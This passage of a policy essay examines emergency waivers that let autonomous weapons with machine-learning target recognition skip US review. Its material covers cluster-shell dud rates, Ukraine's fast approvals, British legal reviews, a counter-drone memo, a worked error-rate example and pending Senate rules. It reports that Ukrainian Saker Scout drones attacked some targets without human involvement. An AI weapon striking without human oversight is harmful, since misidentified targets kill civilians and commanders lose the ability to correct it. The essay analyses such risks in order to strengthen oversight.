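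An emergency often brings a new enemy, place or tactic, and target-recognition software built with machine learning is least predictable in conditions that its tests left out. But some emergencies only mean that a weapon is needed sooner. If a ship's gun has finished most of its trials against missiles and war starts a year earlier than expected, the gun will face much the same missiles over the same kind of sea. A waiver is far easier to defend in that case than for munitions that will be used in snow but were never trained or tested in it.

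A waiver for cluster shells shows how much a weapon's results in war can differ from its test results, although these shells involve no machine learning. US law bars the transfer of cluster munitions if more than 1% of their bomblets fail to explode, because the duds kill civilians later. In July 2023 President Joe Biden used an emergency power to send such shells to Ukraine anyway. The Pentagon said the shells it chose had dud rates of at most 2.35% in tests. For cluster munitions in general, the Congressional Research Service has noted that some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2% to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists often report 10% to 30%.

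Biden's decision may still have been right, since Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells and wanted these for use on its own territory. Ukraine also promised not to fire them into towns, to record where it used them and to clear the duds afterwards. The US directive does not require such promises for a waiver.

Jamming and terrain can also defeat a weapon that engineers have adapted in a hurry. In April 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that a ground-launched version of an air-dropped weapon, which the United States had rushed to Ukraine, did not work. He blamed electronic interference, ground conditions and the tactics for using it, and said that soldiers fighting for their lives try such a weapon a few times and then throw it aside. Soldiers notice when a weapon misses, but they are much less likely to notice when one destroys a tractor ten kilometres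 behind enemy lines and reports it as a tank.

Checks after fielding matter most in an emergency, because the army accepts a higher risk of errors when it rushes a weapon into use. That risk would be less worrying if a monitoring system were already running and developers had shown that they could correct a fault quickly. The waiver allows fielding without either safeguard or finished test results, so the army loses the means of finding and fixing errors.

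Official audits suggest that forces at war don't reliably make up for a skipped review later. In 2010 GAO examined how the Pentagon handled urgent requests from Iraq and Afghanistan. It found that the process for requests involving several services had no formal way to tell senior leaders how the equipment performed. One item stayed in the field for 18 months without meeting the troops' needs. Inventories have also fallen behind, though counting weapons is easier than finding out what each one hit. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine that required close tracking.

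An emergency measure can also stay in place after the emergency ends. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered US forces to stop using cluster munitions with dud rates above 1% by the end of 2018. In November 2017 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped the deadline because replacements were not ready. The Deputy Secretary now also decides on waivers for autonomous weapons. If even a deadline set ten years ahead was dropped, a waiver with no deadline is unlikely to end by itself while troops still rely on the weapon.

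### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine has more experience than any other country of approving AI weapons quickly. Under martial law it simplified the process for bringing new weapons into service, and in 2023 the government set up Brave1, which connects developers with money, testing and combat units. In September 2023 the defence ministry cleared the Saker Scout, a drone whose developers said it could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. *New Scientist* reported the next month that the drones had attacked some targets without human involvement.

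Ukraine's frontline units replace much of the testing a peacetime army would do, because they report faults to developers who may be only a few hours away. This works well for lost links, poor batteries and missed tanks, but badly for wrong strikes, which usually happen where Ukrainian soldiers cannot inspect the wreck. Ukraine also fights mainly on its own land, near a front that many civilians have left, and its own people suffer much of the harm from its mistakes. An American emergency would probably be overseas, so the United States has less reason to trust the same shortcuts.

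Britain has kept more of the process. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must finish a legal review of a new weapon even in an emergency. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham carry out these reviews. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI also requires approval from more senior people for riskier uses of AI. This saves time on low-risk projects and keeps a check on the ones most likely to kill the wrong people. But Britain's rules have not been tested by an invasion, as Ukraine's have.

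### A middle course for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, after a surge of unauthorised drone flights over US bases, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that tries to speed up approvals without skipping them. A spokesman for the task force in charge said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

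Counting delay as a risk corrects a bias, because officials are more likely to be investigated for approving a faulty weapon than for taking eight months to approve a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov, if an approving office does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's front office.

Unlike a waiver, the memo's interim approvals require somebody to have tested the weapon before approval and found the risk low or manageable. The 10-day target for legal reviews starts only when the lawyers have the information they need, so a service that wants a quick answer has a reason to produce its test data early.

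Two other shortcuts would be riskier for learned systems. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Approving officials must also accept other agencies' test results and clearances when their commanders face the same threat. Reusing results makes sense for a radio or a gun mount, but a recogniser may behave differently at another base, even if the drones are identical, because the surrounding birds, buildings and aircraft differ.

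Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent reports that it removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal help and assist in coordinating a "fielding review". It instead sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The reported changes don't affect interim approvals or the treatment of delay, but they make it less clear who coordinates the legal side of fielding.

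The record-keeping is still lopsided because officials must log each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", but the reported rules don't require them to log when an approved weapon hits the wrong target. Officials who see a record of only the delays and refusals will tend to approve weapons. The Pentagon could easily fix this by having the same task force record errors and near misses.

The memo speeds up four processes, but the senior review is not one of them, and many counter-drone weapons are already exempt from that review because they defend bases or ships under supervision. The same approach would suit ground-attack munitions if "manageable" meant a measured error rate in the conditions where forces will use the weapon. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planned command must reach initial operating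 capability by 1 October 2027. The command will add to the pressure for quick approvals.

### Narrower waivers

The US government already limits another kind of waiver more tightly. NSPM-11's exceptions for disfavoured AI suppliers can last a year at most and need a written report. The White House also requires measures to reduce risk and closer oversight for each one. Breaking Defense gives the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of such an exception.

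Paragraph 4.2 of the weapons directive has neither rule. Congress now requires written notice of each waiver but has not limited how long a waiver can last. The rules for keeping a disfavoured software supplier are therefore stricter in this respect than the rules for sending an unreviewed autonomous weapon into combat.

The invented munitions illustrate what different limits might achieve. Suppose again that the unit flies two missions a day and meets ten civilian vehicles on each, and that nobody knows the error rate has risen from the tested 0.02 to 0.10.

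| Waiver | Expected wrong strikes in the first year |
|---|---|
| No limits | 730 |
| Expires after 90 days | 180 |
| Only where the unit meets one civilian vehicle per mission | 73 |
| Congress learns on day 30 and the Pentagon stops the missions | 60 |
| Observers identify every object hit and stop the missions after five days | 10 |

A time limit addresses the objection that emergency waivers become permanent, but only if officials cannot renew a waiver without new evidence. NSPM-11 does not forbid renewing its exceptions. A time limit also does not reduce the risk in the first weeks, when nobody has experience with the weapon in its new setting. A better rule would allow one short waiver and require the full review for any extension.

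Limits on place and target type reduce the danger of unfamiliar conditions only if they match what the testers covered, rather than simply where the war is. For the hypothetical munitions, the Deputy Secretary could allow attacks only on armoured vehicles, in clear weather, on ground that civilians have left. The limits would still fail if civilians came back, and the waiver would be useless to commanders fighting in a snowstorm, who might fairly complain that this is when they need it.

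Monitoring is the most direct way to detect a hidden rise in the error rate. Over five days, the unit would meet about 100 civilian vehicles and should expect two wrong strikes at the tested rate or ten at the higher one. If it stopped using the weapon after six or more wrong strikes, it would stop less than 2% of the time at the tested rate and about 94% of the time at the higher rate. If observers could identify only half of the objects hit, they would need ten days to reach the same confidence, and the expected number of wrong strikes at the higher rate would double to 20.

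The rule would work only if observers could see the wrecks and somebody outside the unit could order the unit to stop. A waiver could therefore limit the munitions to areas where another drone can film the results. This would rule out some heavily jammed areas, where supporters most want autonomy. Monitoring also cannot prevent the mistaken strikes it relies on as evidence.

**Review after the fact** would restore the missing checks. The three officials would hold the ordinary review on a fixed date, using combat results that a test range could not supply. But by then troops would depend on the weapon and a factory would be producing it, so officials would be reluctant to withdraw it. The waiver should therefore lapse automatically unless the officials approve the weapon by the deadline. Those who want to keep it would then have to justify it, though the review would still come too late for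 people killed before it.

The law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, which answers the objection that nobody outside the Pentagon would know about them, but the requirement leaves gaps. Basumallik and colleagues propose that the Pentagon send an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. Otherwise, they warn, waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports. These changes would make it harder to keep a waiver in place permanently without Congress noticing, but they would not make the weapon safer in its first month. Lawmakers would also learn little unless the notices included the number of confirmed wrong strikes.

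Making the waiver expire automatically and requiring the results to be filmed would hinder the commander little on the first day, because the munitions could still fly at once. Limiting where they can be used would hinder the commander more, and a good official would base that limit on the available evidence. If there are even a few days to spare, a short test in the new conditions should come first, since it is the only one of these measures that could reveal the higher error rate before anyone dies.

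### What Congress may change

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would put much of the weapons review into law. Before a weapon is fielded, an official would have to verify that a monitoring system is in place, and each verification would last three years. Weapons that had passed the older review or never gone through it would also have to go through the new process. However, only the under secretary for research would verify weapons, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so probably only one official, instead of three, could block a weapon.

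The bill's waiver is almost the reverse of paragraph 4.2. The under secretary could set aside the updated legal review when a weapon is going into a real conflict or when a "compelling national interest" requires it, but could not set aside testing or monitoring. This protects the checks that matter most for learned behaviour, but it offers little help in an emergency because testing usually takes longer than the legal review. It also lets the under secretary skip a review that the Pentagon's 2012 policy had specifically protected from waivers, and that Article 36 makes compulsory for Britain and most other countries.

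The under secretary could "temporarily" waive the legal review "for longer than one year". The drafters presumably meant *no* longer than one year, but the wording sets no upper limit.

A separate exception covers weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable for the job than approved weapons under continuous supervision, and notify the defence committees. If no committee objected within 30 days, the weapon would be exempt.

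This notice would come before use, unlike the present waiver notice, and would require a comparison with the alternatives. But 30 days is a long wait in an emergency, and the exemption goes too far. It would free the weapon from the bill's review rules, including the three-year renewal, and apparently from its continuing test requirements, which cover only non-exempt weapons. A court might also strike down the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by its own vote.

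The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would require people to be able to supervise and stop these weapons, and would make the Pentagon keep records of how the weapons selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would supply the evidence missing from the counter-drone reports. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester would have to make sure the weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the administration's budget request would cut his office's funding by two-thirds.

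Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee's text does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The Deputy Secretary cannot use a Pentagon directive to set aside a duty set by statute, which suggests that the waiver would no longer apply, at least to the checks in the statute. Pentagon lawyers could reply that Congress knew about the waiver, had just passed a law on reporting it, and would have abolished it explicitly if it had wanted to. Lawmakers could settle this with one sentence. The House committee's version would leave most choices to the Pentagon and give it a year to update its policy. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest that any detailed rules Congress adopts could expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to revisit them.

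The House passed its version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill was still unfinished in early December. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that divisions over the Iran war and the size of the budget made some key lawmakers fear Congress would fail to pass a defence act for the first time in decades.

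On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune said the act had come together well enough to pass if it could be attached to another bill. He took a procedural step towards combining it with a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The negotiators had not yet released the text, so it was unclear whether the act still included the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

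If they are not, their supporters will soon have more power to try again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January.
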